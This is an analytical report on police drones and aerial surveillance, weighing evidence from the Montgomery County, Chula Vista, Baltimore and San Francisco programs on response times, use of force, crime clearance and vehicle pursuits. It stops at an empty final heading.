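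From December 2025 to April 2026, Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former Salt Lake City police officer of 20 years, ran what his employer, the University of South Carolina, describes as the world's first randomized controlled trial of using drones as first responders. Police sent drones to 652 calls. The median drone arrived 4.6 minutes after the 911 call, and the median patrol officer after 12.3 minutes. When both went, the drone arrived first nearly 74 percent of the time. In 19.5 percent of deployments, the pilot judged that nobody needed to go in person. These figures come from the university's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*.

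The county's drones fly at about 35 mph, no faster than a patrol car hurrying to a call, so their advantage comes mostly from leaving earlier. Almost half of them arrived before a dispatcher had sent any officer. In April 2024 the department's dashboard showed an average drone arrival time of just over one minute, according to WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024). The dashboard most likely timed arrivals from launch, while Mourtgos timed them from the 911 call. Only the time from the 911 call can be fairly compared with patrol response times.

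All of these numbers are counts from calls that got a drone, and police could have compiled them without a trial. A randomized trial is trustworthy because chance decides who gets the treatment, so its result would be the difference between the calls, or days, assigned to drones and those that were not. The university announced two findings that may be of this kind. Typical response times fell, and response times improved even on calls without a drone. It gave no figures for either finding and did not explain what Mourtgos had randomized.

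The strength of the finding about calls without a drone depends heavily on how Mourtgos randomized. If he randomized individual calls, the ones without drones were his comparison group, and he would need another benchmark to know that they had improved. If he randomized days or shifts, he could compare ordinary calls on drone days with ordinary calls on other days, which would be strong evidence. Comparing them with an earlier period would be much weaker evidence, because response times also change with staffing and the season.

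The university takes the improvement as a sign that drones relieved patrol officers of work. The calls that drones closed seem too few to explain the improvement. At 19.5 percent of 652, they numbered about 127 in five months, or less than one a day. Even if each would have taken an officer an hour, the time saved is small for a police department serving about a million people, although the drones covered only part of the county. Drones may also have shortened the calls that officers attended, for example by showing them where to go.

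### Calls that police close without sending anyone

When no officer goes to a call, nobody can get hurt in a confrontation with one. Several programs publish how often they don't send an officer, though most of the figures come from police departments or companies that sell drones.

Chula Vista has the longest record. *Chula Vista Police Department's Unmanned Aircraft System Program* (Hickman and Jenkins, 2024), a case study funded by the Justice Department, reported that drones had gone to nearly 9,000 calls since 2018 and that police had closed 2,160 of them without sending a patrol unit. The police department does not formally evaluate the program. Figures for Schenectady, New York, come from *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026), a National League of Cities article written by the drone maker BRINC. Figures for Lakewood and Los Angeles come from Skydio, which supplied the drones.

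| Program and period | Drone calls or flights | Closed without an officer | Drone arrived first | Arrests with a drone's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County, five months | 652 | 19.5% | 74%, when both went | not given |
| Chula Vista, 2018 to about 2021 | nearly 9,000 | 24% | not given | almost 1,000 |
| Schenectady, 2025 to June 2026 | 1,529 | 33% | 57% | 84 |
| Lakewood, first 11 weeks | 590 | 38% | not given | 59 |
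| Lakewood, first 26 weeks | over 1,500 | 41% | 80% | not given |
| Los Angeles pilot | not given | not given | 73% | not given |

The only share measured by an outside researcher is also the lowest, but the others may still be accurate because the programs fly to different calls. Montgomery County and Chula Vista concentrate on high-priority calls, where officers are more often needed. A department can raise its share by flying to more trivial calls.

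Closing a call with a drone also doesn't necessarily prevent a confrontation. A San Francisco police spokesman gave Mission Local (2026) the example of an illegally parked car that is gone by the time a drone arrives. An officer sent there would have found nobody to confront, so the drone saves the officer a drive. In other cases, the drone replaces a long wait or no response at all. Sergeant Anthony Molina of the Chula Vista police said in an interview for Government Technology's *Drone Cops* that on a number of calls "officers were not available, but the drone was."

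Reports of suspicious people are more promising. These calls, along with disturbances and welfare checks, are the ones Chula Vista's drone operators are most likely to close. An officer who answers such a report usually has to approach and question a stranger, even one who is only waiting for a friend. An operator who can see that from the air spares the person the encounter. This would probably matter most to Black residents. *Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022*, a federal survey report (Tapp and Davis, 2024), found that among people who had any contact with police that year, 3.7 percent of Black people and 1.4 percent of white people said officers had threatened or used force.

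Welfare checks are riskier to close using only a drone, because a drone outside a house can't show whether somebody is lying on the kitchen floor. Chula Vista's operators can phone the caller before deciding whether to close the call, which helps when the caller is a worried neighbor but less when the caller is the person in trouble. A department could measure how often it closes calls by mistake by counting how often police had to go to an address within a day of closing a call there.

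### When a faster arrival leads to an arrest

Departments usually present faster response as a benefit to the public. The pilot program in Oceanside, California, halved response times on top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). Arriving sooner also means finding more people still at the scene. Many suspects leave before a patrol car arrives 12 minutes after a call, but a drone that arrives after five minutes can keep them in view until officers come to make an arrest.

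One Chula Vista sergeant told Hickman and Jenkins that many arrests happen only because the drone arrived quickly and followed the suspect. In those cases tracking adds a confrontation, because without the drone the person would have got away, at least that day.

Arrests per drone call have also increased. According to Government Technology, Chula Vista's drones assisted in almost 1,000 arrests in their first 9,000 calls, and in a total of 3,038 after more than 20,000 calls. The rate was therefore 11 percent for the earlier calls and roughly 18 percent for the later ones. The department has stopped flying to some kinds of calls because of privacy concerns, which may have left a more serious mix of calls. Some of these suspects would have been caught without drones.

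Tapp and Davis report that 1.5 percent of people who had contact with police in 2022 experienced force or the threat of it. If sending an officer to each of the 497 calls that Schenectady closed from the air would have carried the same risk, closing them that way prevented roughly seven or eight uses or threats of force. But the survey counts handcuffing as force, so nearly every arrest adds a use of force. If eight of the 84 arrests happened only because of the drone, the program caused about as much force as it prevented.

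This comparison is crude. The survey measures risk per person over a year, not per call, and handcuffing a burglar is a far smaller harm than shooting one. Many residents would say arrests are the point of the program. Still, the calls that drones close without an officer are probably quiet ones that carried below-average risk. If drones make policing less violent overall, most of the gain has to come from how officers behave on the calls they still attend.

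### Officers who know what to expect

Chula Vista's program grew out of the idea that officers behave better when they know what they are walking into. After police in a neighboring city were involved in a shooting in 2016, the department began sending plainclothes officers in unmarked cars ahead of uniformed ones to report what they saw. It began using drones for this two years later, which is why Chief Roxana Kennedy told the researchers that "CVPD had a drone program two years before we ever purchased a drone."

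The program's best-known success involved a man reported to be playing with a gun outside a crowded taco restaurant. The drone's operator zoomed in and saw him light a cigarette with the object, which was a novelty lighter. Officers approached calmly, and police told Hickman and Jenkins that without the drone, an officer might have shot the man if he had failed to obey orders.

In another case a caller reported a woman firing a gun in a seaside parking lot. The drone operator found her, described her, and watched her get into the back of a red SUV. Two patrol cars blocked the exits, and officers ordered everybody out with their hands up. The passengers shouted that it was an airsoft gun, and they were right. Nobody was hurt, but the toy had looked like a real gun from the air, so the operator's report made the threat seem more certain than it was.

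A drone could make things worse mainly by giving officers wrong information. Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested the effect of such information on about 300 officers in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020). The officers answered a simulated trespassing call in which a man suddenly pulled a phone from his pocket. Of those who had heard nothing about an object, 28 percent shot him. The share was 6 percent when the dispatcher had said he seemed to be talking on a phone, and 62 percent when the dispatcher had wrongly said he seemed to be holding a gun.

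A correct report cut mistaken shootings by 22 percentage points, and a wrong one added 34. At those rates, an operator who always named the object would have to be right about 61 percent of the time to prevent as many mistaken shootings as they caused. Operators with a good zoom lens are probably right more often, and they can also say when they can't tell. Results from a simulator may not hold on the street, and officers who can watch the video themselves may rely less on an operator's description. But the experiment suggests that accurate information could prevent many mistaken shootings, and that careless guesses are dangerous.

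The effect of a drone operator's report also depends on what officers already expect. In the lighter case, the caller had said "gun" before the drone took off, so the operator could hardly have alarmed the officers further, and a correct report could help a lot. On a welfare check or a loitering call, officers expect no weapon, so an operator who mistakes a dark object for a pistol turns a routine visit into an armed response. A department that sends drones to more of its minor calls therefore gives its operators more chances to do harm.

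Operators could reduce this risk by reporting only what they see, such as "a dark object in his right hand," and saying how sure they are. Chula Vista uses sworn officers as operators because they know what their colleagues need to hear. That experience should help them describe a scene, but it may also make them quicker to judge that an object is a weapon.

### Waiting at a distance

The remaining argument, made in Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders*, is that an early look from a drone gives officers more time and makes force less likely. An officer standing six feet from a man with a knife may have a second to decide whether to shoot. An officer behind a car 100 feet away can talk, call for help or let the man calm down, but officers often feel they have to move in so as not to lose sight of him. A drone overhead removes that reason for moving in because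 it can keep him in view.

The best support comes from a study of police training rather than of drones. In 2019 police in Louisville, Kentucky, trained their patrol officers in ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics), a Police Executive Research Forum program that teaches officers to slow down, keep their distance and use cover when someone is in crisis and does not have a gun. Robin Engel and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of De-escalation Training on Police Behavior* (2022), randomized the order in which the city's patrol divisions took the course, so the divisions still waiting served as a comparison. Uses of force fell by about 28 percent, injuries to members of the public by 26 percent and injuries to officers by 36 percent. With fewer than ten divisions, chance differences between them could account for some of this, but the result is encouraging.

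Louisville trained its officers in what to do with extra time. A drone can give officers that time, but they still need to learn how to use it. An officer who wants to get the call over with may go in faster because the video shows where the suspect is and which way he is facing. Departments that buy drones without such training are assuming that officers will choose to wait.

Hickman and Jenkins describe one case in which police sent drones ahead of officers. During the research team's visit, Chula Vista police went to check on a person in a mental health crisis who owned several registered guns. A pilot in a park about a mile away flew a drone over the house to look for exits and open windows, while other officers checked the person's phone location and spoke to people close to them. When nobody answered the door, the pilot flew a smaller drone inside and searched two of the three floors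 before officers went in. Officers carried these drones in their cars. The drones that launch from rooftops to 911 calls can't search inside a house, because they fly outdoors and high above the street.

Officers can't always hold back while a drone watches. In 2019 the operator of a Chula Vista drone watched an attack during a domestic dispute involving a car and a motorcycle. The people below seemed not to notice the drone, and the operator could only describe the violence to a dispatcher and call for a patrol unit. Police who hold back while somebody is being beaten protect themselves but leave the victim in danger. The argument for keeping officers at a distance is strongest when the only person in danger is the one they have come to see.

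Using drones to slow down also fits poorly with how departments measure success, because patrol cars would arrive later and calls would last longer. Mourtgos and his colleagues have completed a second study with a large urban police department, which they expected to publish in the summer of 2026. It measures "time to clearance," the time between officers responding to a call and resolving it. A department whose officers had learned to wait could look worse on that measure, even if it hurt fewer people. The researchers also planned to report on use of force and costs, which would help distinguish patience from inefficiency.

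### Why the trial could not have shown less force

Even government supporters of drones are cautious about this benefit. CJTTEC's guide says drones "may" help with de-escalation and advises departments to record uses of force with and without a drone. Maftah (2026), in *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations*, reports that a review by UC Berkeley's Criminal Law & Justice Center rated the existing evidence on force as anecdotal.

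The Montgomery County trial was too small to show whether drones reduce force, because force is rare. If 1.5 percent of calls involve force, 652 calls would produce about ten cases. Louisville's training cut force by roughly a quarter. A similar effect from drones would reduce ten cases to seven or eight, but a count of ten often varies by three in either direction by chance alone.

A standard formula gives the number of calls that each group in a trial would need:

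calls per group = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the share of calls with force when no drone is sent, and q is the share when one is. The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The table assumes drones cut force by a quarter.

| Share of calls with force | Expected cases in 652 calls | Cases after a one-quarter cut | Calls needed in each group |
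|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 2 | 43,700 |
| 1.5% | 10 | 7 | 14,400 |
| 5% | 33 | 24 | 4,200 |

At Montgomery County's pace of 130 drone calls a month, filling the drone group at the 1.5 percent rate would take more than nine years. The true rate could be much higher or lower. A person may have several contacts with police in a year, which makes the rate per contact lower than the survey's figure. The 1.5 percent also includes handcuffing and threats, so a study of serious force alone would be nearer the top row. But drones often go to robberies and assaults, where force is more common than in an average contact.

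If the rate on those calls is near 5 percent, a single busy program could run the test. Chula Vista's drones went to 4,600 calls in 2023. If the city had kept the drones grounded for a random half of those calls, it would have reached the required 8,400 in under two years. Police would have to fly to only half of the serious calls they could reach, which is hard to ask of a department that believes drones save lives. Several cities could share the burden by running the same trial at once.

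San Francisco police designed a trial in which pilots flip a coin over thousands of low-priority calls. *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026), the trial's public registration, lists waiting times and call outcomes as the main measures but does not list force.

Researchers would also have to count force per 911 call rather than per officer visit, because drones can reduce the number of calls officers attend. Suppose 15 of 1,000 calls end in force, and drones then allow a department to close 200 harmless calls without sending an officer. Officers now attend 800 calls and still use force in 15, so the rate per visit rises from 1.5 to 1.9 percent. A department that looked only at the calls its officers attended would wrongly conclude that drones had made them more violent.

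One good trial might not be enough either. Police also adopted body cameras in the hope of reducing force. In an early randomized trial, officers were about half as likely to use force on shifts with cameras, but a later review of many studies found inconsistent effects, as *From Weapons to Events* (2026) summarizes. Agencies are adopting drones faster than researchers are testing them. The FAA issued more than 950 waivers to police, fire and rescue agencies in the eight months from April 2025, roughly up to the start of Mourtgos's trial, according to its *Drone Debrief*.

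## What did Baltimore learn from filming the whole city?

In 2020 Baltimore became the first US city to sign a contract for planes to record it continuously, according to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism. Police had already tried this kind of surveillance in 2016 without telling the public. They announced the 2020 program and let outside researchers study it, so Baltimore offers the best evidence of what filming a whole city achieves. Most of that evidence is about solving crimes rather than avoiding chases.

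### The undisclosed flights of 2016

Homicides in Baltimore rose sharply in 2015, and police solved a smaller share of them. In January 2016 the police department began working with Persistent Surveillance Systems of Dayton, Ohio. The company's founder, Ross McNutt, a former Air Force officer, developed the cameras to find bombers in Iraq and Afghanistan. The company's plane circled for up to ten hours at a time and photographed about 30 square miles, as Stanley (2016) described in *Baltimore Police Secretly Running Aerial Mass-Surveillance Eye in the Sky*.

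Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the flights on August 23, five days after they had stopped. The mayor said she had only recently learned of the program, though she supported it. Police later put the total at roughly 100 flights and 314 hours, according to Fortune (2016). Officials said in October that the program would continue, but the planes did not return until 2020.

The Texas philanthropists Laura and John Arnold paid for the flights. The Police Foundation, a research group now called the National Policing Institute, helped arrange the money and then reviewed the program. It found nothing to contradict the department's claim that the flights were never meant to be secret, according to Baltimore Fishbowl, a local news site. That finding deserves little weight, because the foundation had helped start the program and even the mayor had not known about it. The National Policing Institute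 (2017) also concluded that the planes might help police solve more crimes at lower cost, but needed more rigorous evaluation.

The foundation's review covered the last two months of flights, when police used the images in 105 cases. Only five were homicides and 15 were shootings, while 42 were traffic accidents, 16 were hit-and-runs and four were complaints about dirt bikes. More than half of the cases were therefore traffic collisions, although police had turned to the planes because of a rise in killings. The images were useful for collisions, since police identified the driver responsible in 35 of the 42 accidents. But two years later, the Baltimore Sun reported that the footage may or may not have helped close one of roughly 100 murder cases from the period of the flights.

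### The public pilot of 2020

Michael Harrison, who became police commissioner in 2019, doubted that the planes worked, but in December of that year he backed a public trial, according to Axios' *Baltimore revives controversial "spy plane" surveillance pilot* (2019). The city's Board of Estimates, which approves contracts, voted for the trial on April 1, 2020, and the planes flew from May 1 to October 31. Arnold Ventures, the Arnolds' philanthropic organization, paid the trial's $3.7 million cost and also paid for three of the four outside evaluations.

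The contract allowed flights only in daylight and only to investigate murders, nonfatal shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. The company was supposed to fly three planes over areas where 92 percent of the previous year's murders had occurred. It began with one, which covered about 30 percent of the city, and about two months later added a second, which raised coverage to 60 percent. CBS News' *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program* said a third plane launched in September, but according to RAND, the research organization that evaluated the pilot program's effect on crime, that plane never did any surveillance.

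The planes missed most of the crimes they were meant to record. The table uses figures from the Baltimore Police Department's *Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Pilot Program Mid Term Review* (2020), which covers May 1 through August 20.

| Crime | Reported | While a plane was flying | In a plane's view | Worked by analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 121 | 30 | 17 | 22 |
| Nonfatal shooting | 224 | 37 | 23 | 27 |
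| Armed robbery | 494 | 115 | 61 | 46 |
| Carjacking | 142 | 33 | 16 | 12 |
| All four | 981 | 215 | 117 | 107 |

Almost four in five of these crimes happened when no plane was in the air. The cameras could have recorded 17 of the 121 homicides. Analysts nevertheless worked on 22 homicides and 27 shootings, more than the cameras could have recorded, so in at least nine cases they must have used the images for something other than following people from the scene.

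### From a shooting to a face

When a detective asked for help with a shooting, an analyst found the scene in the images and tracked a person by clicking on the same dot in one picture after another. Following someone through one hour of images took at least two hours of work. The company employed 25 to 30 trackers and analysts for this. The Policing Project (2020), a group at New York University's law school that audited the pilot, reported that the staff never ran short of time to do what the police asked.

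Analysts labeled each track as a likely suspect, an associate, a possible witness, uninvolved, or undetermined. They also noted behavior such as running from the scene or taking side streets. When a dot passed a street camera, the software showed the exact second, so detectives did not have to search hours of video. One tracked person passed more than 70 of the city's cameras. In another case, analysts tracked a suspect past a store's private camera. Detectives got his face from the store's video, identified him with facial recognition software and arrested him.

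The company had to give detectives a first briefing within 18 hours and a full report within 72. That is fast enough to help a murder investigation but much too slow to help an officer decide whether to chase a car.

### Did the planes help solve crimes?

By late July, police credited the images with helping in one homicide arrest. Their September review counted 17 arrests in cases from May through July that had aerial evidence. The counts may differ partly because some of the 17 arrests came after July, and partly because police can have aerial evidence in a case but solve it some other way.

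In the review's longer period, through August 20, police made arrests in 17.8 percent of the cases with aerial evidence and 14.2 percent of the rest. Only 107 cases had aerial evidence, so the difference of 3.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 points lower with aerial evidence to 11 points higher. Police made arrests in 27 percent of homicides with aerial evidence and 16 percent of those without, but for armed robberies the figures were 9 percent with it and 15 percent without.

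RAND (2021) made a better comparison in a preliminary evaluation by looking only at crimes that police had not solved within a day. Police solve many crimes by catching somebody at the scene or soon afterwards, and a plane can add little to those. Among the crimes still unsolved after a day, the clearance rate was 7 percentage points higher for cases with aerial evidence than for similar cases without it, a statistically significant difference. But the program had supplied evidence for just 10 percent of the crimes it was designed to help investigate, and RAND estimated that it may have helped solve 11 additional crimes in six months.

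The program had a small effect on the whole city. If 10 of every 100 target crimes had aerial evidence, and that evidence raised the chance of solving each one by 7 percentage points, police solved 0.7 extra crimes per 100. This overstates the effect, because the 7 points apply only to crimes that police had not solved within a day. At the rate in the police review, Baltimore would have had about 1,600 target crimes in six months, so police would have solved about 11 extra crimes, which matches RAND's estimate.

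With enough planes to cover the whole city during the hours they flew, the program would have filmed 22 percent of target crimes, which by the same calculation gives 1.5 extra solved crimes per 100. Doing much better would have required longer hours or night flights. The company's cameras can follow cars in the dark by their headlights, but the police had ruled out flying at night.

The pilot cost $3.7 million, or about $340,000 for each additional crime solved. Many people would think that worth paying to solve a murder, but half of the target crimes were armed robberies. Halfway through the pilot, Harrison told reporters that taxpayers probably would not support the program, given its results and a cost that could reach $8 million a year.

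### Why the 7 points may not be the planes' doing

All the crimes the planes recorded happened in daylight, and most of the others probably did not. Daytime crimes may be easier to solve because more people are around to see them and street cameras record clearer images. Suppose police eventually solved 20 percent of slow daytime cases and 13 percent of slow nighttime ones without using aerial images. The crimes the planes recorded would still have a higher clearance rate. RAND describes its comparison cases as similar, so it may have accounted for some of this difference. But the police review listed the difference between day and night crimes as an unanswered question, along with whether detectives would have solved the same cases without the planes.

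Requests from detectives could also distort the comparison, because some of the cases analysts worked on began with a license plate or a suspect's address that detectives already had. Those cases were further along than a typical unsolved shooting. But by leaving out crimes that police solved within a day, RAND may have missed some that an early briefing from the analysts helped to solve.

A fairer test would compare crimes at the same hours in the same neighborhoods on days when the planes flew and days when they were grounded. Weather and mechanical problems cut flying time in at least four weeks of the pilot. Mechanical problems are especially useful here because rain also keeps shooters and witnesses indoors. There may have been too few such days to give a clear answer.

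Looking only at the cases that analysts worked on also misses effects elsewhere. Aerial images could free detectives to work on other cases or take time away from those cases. They could also shift crime to nighttime. RAND planned to examine clearance and crime citywide and expected to finish in April 2022. Its published study, *Evaluating Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Program*, is still labeled an interim report, and no citywide results seem to have followed.

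McNutt had predicted that the planes could cut murders by 20 to 30 percent, mostly by making people afraid of getting caught. There was no such drop. Baltimore had 191 homicides by late July 2020, against 196 by the same point in 2019. The pandemic makes the two years hard to compare, and the prediction wasn't fully tested because one plane covered 30 percent of the city for much of that time. The city's homicide rate later fell much more without aircraft, dropping about 60 percent from 2022 to 2025, according to Struhl and Braga (2026).

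### What police promised and what they did

The Policing Project's auditors interviewed staff at the department and the company, and reviewed examples of their work. They concluded that both had mostly followed the contract, with two important exceptions.

| Promise | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Investigate only four violent crimes | Kept |
| Fly only in daylight | Kept |
| No live tracking except in an emergency | Kept; the shortest delay was a few hours |
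| Follow people only to and from crime scenes | Broken |
| Delete images after 45 days unless an investigation needs them | Broken for most images |
| Have an independent auditor check compliance | The auditor started in July, two months late |

Police called the uses that went beyond crime scenes "Supplemental Requests," a term that does not appear in the contract. The department's lawyers approved these uses after the flights had begun. In one, detectives investigating a shooting asked analysts to watch the home of a suspect's mother and identify the vehicles that came and went. In another, analysts followed a car on July 17, 18 and 22. They found it again each day using plate readers and street cameras, and listed 11 places where it stopped, including two gas stations. On the last day, they noted that a woman was driving.

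All of these requests related to one of the four crimes, and watching a suspect's relatives is ordinary detective work. The auditors objected because starting from a crime scene had limited whom the police could follow. Anyone can check afterwards that a shooting happened at a certain place and time, but it is much harder to check whether detectives had good reason to watch somebody's mother. The company set its own limit of four days for following anyone under a single request, but detectives could make several requests.

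The department's lawyers told a federal appeals court that police could retrace someone's movements for at most 12 hours. The auditors warned the lawyers before oral argument that this and other statements were inaccurate, and then wrote to the court themselves. In June 2021 the full court ruled, 8 to 7, that the department's use of the data without a warrant was unconstitutional. The department insisted it had kept to the contract, but the Pulitzer Center reported that it had acknowledged in a December 2020 court filing that it followed a vehicle on several days.

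The second broken promise affected everyone in the city. The company could not reliably save only the part of an image that showed a suspect's route, and it thought the rest might be useful to prosecutors or defense lawyers. So whenever detectives asked for images from a day when the planes had recorded something relevant, the company kept that entire day. Analysts worked 107 cases in the first 112 days. If those cases had been spread randomly, about 60 percent of days would have had at least one, and the true share is probably higher because the planes did not fly every day.

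The auditors found that the company would keep a "substantial majority" of the images indefinitely, and that nothing stopped detectives from searching them again for a different case. The company has also kept everything from 2016. Video from Baltimore's street cameras, by comparison, is normally deleted after 28 days. A rule to delete unneeded images does very little if one crime is enough to justify keeping a whole day's images.

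The planes also filmed some residents more than others. In the first five months, 99 percent of the flights circled over the east and west of the city, areas with large Black populations. They flew during several large protests after George Floyd's murder. Police said they did not use the images to investigate protesters, and the auditors reported no case of it. But the company recorded the marches along with everything else, and it kept the images from any day with a relevant request from detectives.

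### What residents thought

The University of Baltimore surveyed 844 residents in June and July 2020, concentrating on neighborhoods with the most crime and poverty. In the university's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support for City's Aerial Investigation Research Program* (2020), 55 percent supported the planes, 27 percent opposed them and 9 percent were unsure. Support for using them to investigate homicides was higher, at 65 percent. Among those who opposed the planes or were unsure, 54 percent gave privacy as a reason.

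Only about 5 percent of the people contacted took part, and the university warned that they did not represent the city. People who answer a long survey about the police may well be friendlier to the police than those who don't. Still, the result makes it unlikely that residents uniformly hated being watched. Joyous Jones, an elder at a Baptist church whose members see shootings nearby, told reporters that the New York auditors "can't speak for me and for the citizens of Baltimore."

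About 45 percent of the residents surveyed believed that the plane's video could identify a person, and 56 percent believed that the planes could track people live. The survey organizers counted both answers as wrong, but residents were closer to the truth than that suggests. Nobody could be identified from the images alone, but combining them with street camera footage regularly made this possible. The company could have followed people with a delay of only a few seconds, and only its contract prevented this.

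Residents in that survey didn't yet know about the kept images or the car that analysts had followed for several days. *Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Project* (Cotten, Wasileski and colleagues, 2021) reported a second survey, conducted in the spring of 2021, after the audit. Of its 356 respondents, 55.9 percent supported the planes, almost exactly the same share as in the first survey. But just 2 percent of those contacted responded, and fewer than half of the respondents said they had kept up with news about the planes, so many may never have heard about the audit. The steady support is therefore weak evidence that the broken promises did not trouble people much.

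### Other cities

Baltimore also let the company demonstrate its system to other potential customers. It had been trying for years to win a large contract with a city. It worked briefly in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, in 2009, where its images helped solve a murder. In 2012 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department tried the system over Compton without telling residents or elected leaders. Opposition over civil liberties blocked a proposal in Dayton, the company's home city, and another in Miami-Dade County in 2017. Philadelphia was not interested either.

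St. Louis came closest to following Baltimore. In December 2020 its aldermen were considering a three-year agreement that would have let police use the planes for burglary, car theft, drug trafficking and illegal dumping as well as violent crime. The next month, a day before RAND announced its preliminary results, Arnold Ventures (2021) said it would not invest further in the program or pay for one in St. Louis. Baltimore formally ended its contract in April 2021. Its new mayor, Brandon Scott, had voted against the planes as president of the city council.

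In both the St. Louis list and the 2016 cases, police who were free to choose wanted the planes for everyday offenses as well as murders. Baltimore kept to its written list of four crimes for the whole pilot, so a clear rule can keep police from expanding the planes' use, at least for six months with auditors watching.

### Did filming the city replace any confrontations?

The evaluators studied crime, clearance rates, civil liberties and public opinion, but nobody studied whether the planes affected chases, stops or use of force. There would probably have been little to measure, because the contract ruled out the uses most likely to replace a chase. Patrol officers could not ask where a fleeing car was at that moment. The planes also could not be used to track a driver who had only run a red light and fled, because that was not one of the four crimes the contract covered. Police discussed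 using the planes to find people with open warrants for those crimes, which might have let officers choose a safe time and place for the arrest, but decided that the contract did not allow it.

Police would have needed to do more surveillance to test whether the planes could replace chases. An officer can more confidently drop back from a fleeing car if someone can find out an hour later where it went, but that means tracking people who have committed only minor offenses and keeping images of everyone else in case a driver flees. The 2016 flights came closer to this kind of surveillance. If analysts could identify the driver in 35 of 42 traffic accidents, they could probably have found many drivers who fled traffic stops. But those flights were undisclosed, and there are no records of what patrol officers would otherwise have done.

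The effect measured in Baltimore was mostly what the report calls a complement. Of the 21 cases with aerial evidence that police had closed by late August 2020, 19 ended in an arrest, so most of RAND's 11 additional solved crimes would also have meant an additional arrest. These suspects were wanted for shootings and robberies, and few residents would have preferred that police leave them alone. Better evidence may also have spared some innocent people a visit from detectives, since analysts could rule out people who had only walked past. Neither the police nor the evaluators counted how often that happened.

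## Once police can track, do they chase less or watch more?

Unlike Baltimore, San Francisco expressly allowed its police to use aircraft in place of a chase. In March 2024, 54 percent of voters approved Proposition E, which let the San Francisco Police Department (SFPD) fly drones "along with or in lieu of" vehicle pursuits. The measure also let officers chase drivers over any felony or "violent misdemeanor" (KQED, 2025). Until then, they could generally do so only over a violent felony or an immediate risk to public safety. The state penal code doesn't define a violent misdemeanor, and prosecutors and officers told Mission Local that they didn't know what the term meant.

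San Francisco loosened its limits on police chases at about the same time that it bought drones meant to replace chases. Before the vote, supporters said drones could reduce injuries by taking police cars out of chases. But Ciara Keegan, whose car had recently been hit in Oakland by a robbery suspect fleeing San Francisco police, told CalMatters she was worried that chases would become more frequent and hurt more people.

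### Chases and drone flights since 2018

Keegan was right about the frequency, at least at first.

| Period | Pursuits | Pursuits per month | Drone flights per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022, yearly average | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 2023 | 42 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | not known | not known | 8 in May, then dozens |
| January 2025 | 30 | 30 | dozens |
| February–September 2025 | 105 | 13 | over 100 by spring, 169 in May |
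| October–December 2025 | 21 | 7 | rising |
| February 2026 | not known | not known | over 600 |
| July 2026 | not known | not known | about 700 |

The pursuit figures through 2023 come from highway patrol records that CalMatters obtained, and those for 2025 come from SFPD's *Emergency Response and Pursuit Driving Annual Report to the Police Commission*. ABC7 analyzed the city's flight log in *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026), and the San Francisco Chronicle did so in an article that GovTech ran as *San Francisco Police Used Drones Nearly 1,400 Times Since 2024*. The latest figure comes from *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (Kafton, 2026). The next annual pursuit report will cover 2026, so it can't appear before 2027.

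The most important missing figure is the total number of pursuits in 2024, the year the rules changed. The department's early-warning system gives officers a point whenever they drive in a pursuit, but SFPD's *Early Intervention System 4th Quarter 2024* (2025) lists no pursuit points at eight stations for the second half of that year. This is almost certainly a recording failure, since the department acknowledged a "significant data gap" in the system from May 2024. The system was working a year later. SFPD's *Early Intervention System 4th Quarter 2025 Report* lists 20 pursuit points at the city's stations for the last quarter of 2025, and the annual report lists 21 pursuits for those months.

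The 2025 total of 156 includes 48 pursuits that police "cancelled," and it is unclear whether the older figures include cancelled pursuits. Collision rates offer a clue. From 2018 through 2022, 40 percent of the city's chases ended in a collision. In 2025, 46 did, which is 29 percent of all 156 pursuits but 43 percent of the 108 that police continued. If the older figures left out cancelled pursuits, the earlier average of 28 chases a year should be compared with 108, and chases were about as likely to end in a crash as before. If the older figures included them, chases rose more than fivefold and a smaller share ended in a crash. Either way, the increase is too large for a counting change to explain.

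The pursuit count also leaves out chases of motorized scooters, because the rules in the City of San Francisco's *Approval to adopt DGO 5.05* (2024) treat them like foot pursuits. A drone that follows a thief on a scooter can therefore prevent a dangerous chase without changing the count.

Training flights also make the flight figures hard to interpret. ABC7 found 274 training flights in January 2026 and more than 600 "surveillance flights" the next month, but the second number may include training. The log republished as AH Datalytics' *San Francisco Police Department, CA* includes training and lists 7,481 flights through June 2026. Subtracting the 1,371 that the Chronicle counted through August 2025 leaves about 610 a month since then, so flights did increase, even if some of the growth was training.

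### Why chases rose

The looser rule is the best explanation for the increase. SFPD's *Department Notice 24-164* (2024) describes the new pursuit order, which came out at the end of October 2024. In January 2025 alone, police chased more drivers than in an average full year before 2023.

The reasons for the chases also fit the change in the rule. In 2025, 29 pursuits began with an assault, robbery, carjacking, kidnapping or homicide, almost exactly the old yearly average for all chases. Another 66 began with a stolen car and 16 with a burglary, offenses that would rarely have justified a chase under the old rule. A few are hard to justify even under the new rule. Police listed two pursuits under "traffic violation" and one under petty theft, yet judged all 156 pursuits to be within policy.

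Crime was falling, so rising crime can't explain the increase in chases. Better reporting may explain a little of it, since the 2024 order required officers to email a copy of each pursuit report to the department's driving unit. Chases had already risen to 42 in 2023, before any rule changed.

The extra chases hurt people. Police reported 47 injuries from pursuits in 2025, up from nine or ten a year before 2023, according to Mission Local. Twenty-three of the injuries were to people who had nothing to do with the chase, and three of those were severe. Nobody died, but at the national rate of one death per 130 to 200 pursuits, a city with 156 pursuits a year would often have a year without a death.

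### Did drones bring chases down again?

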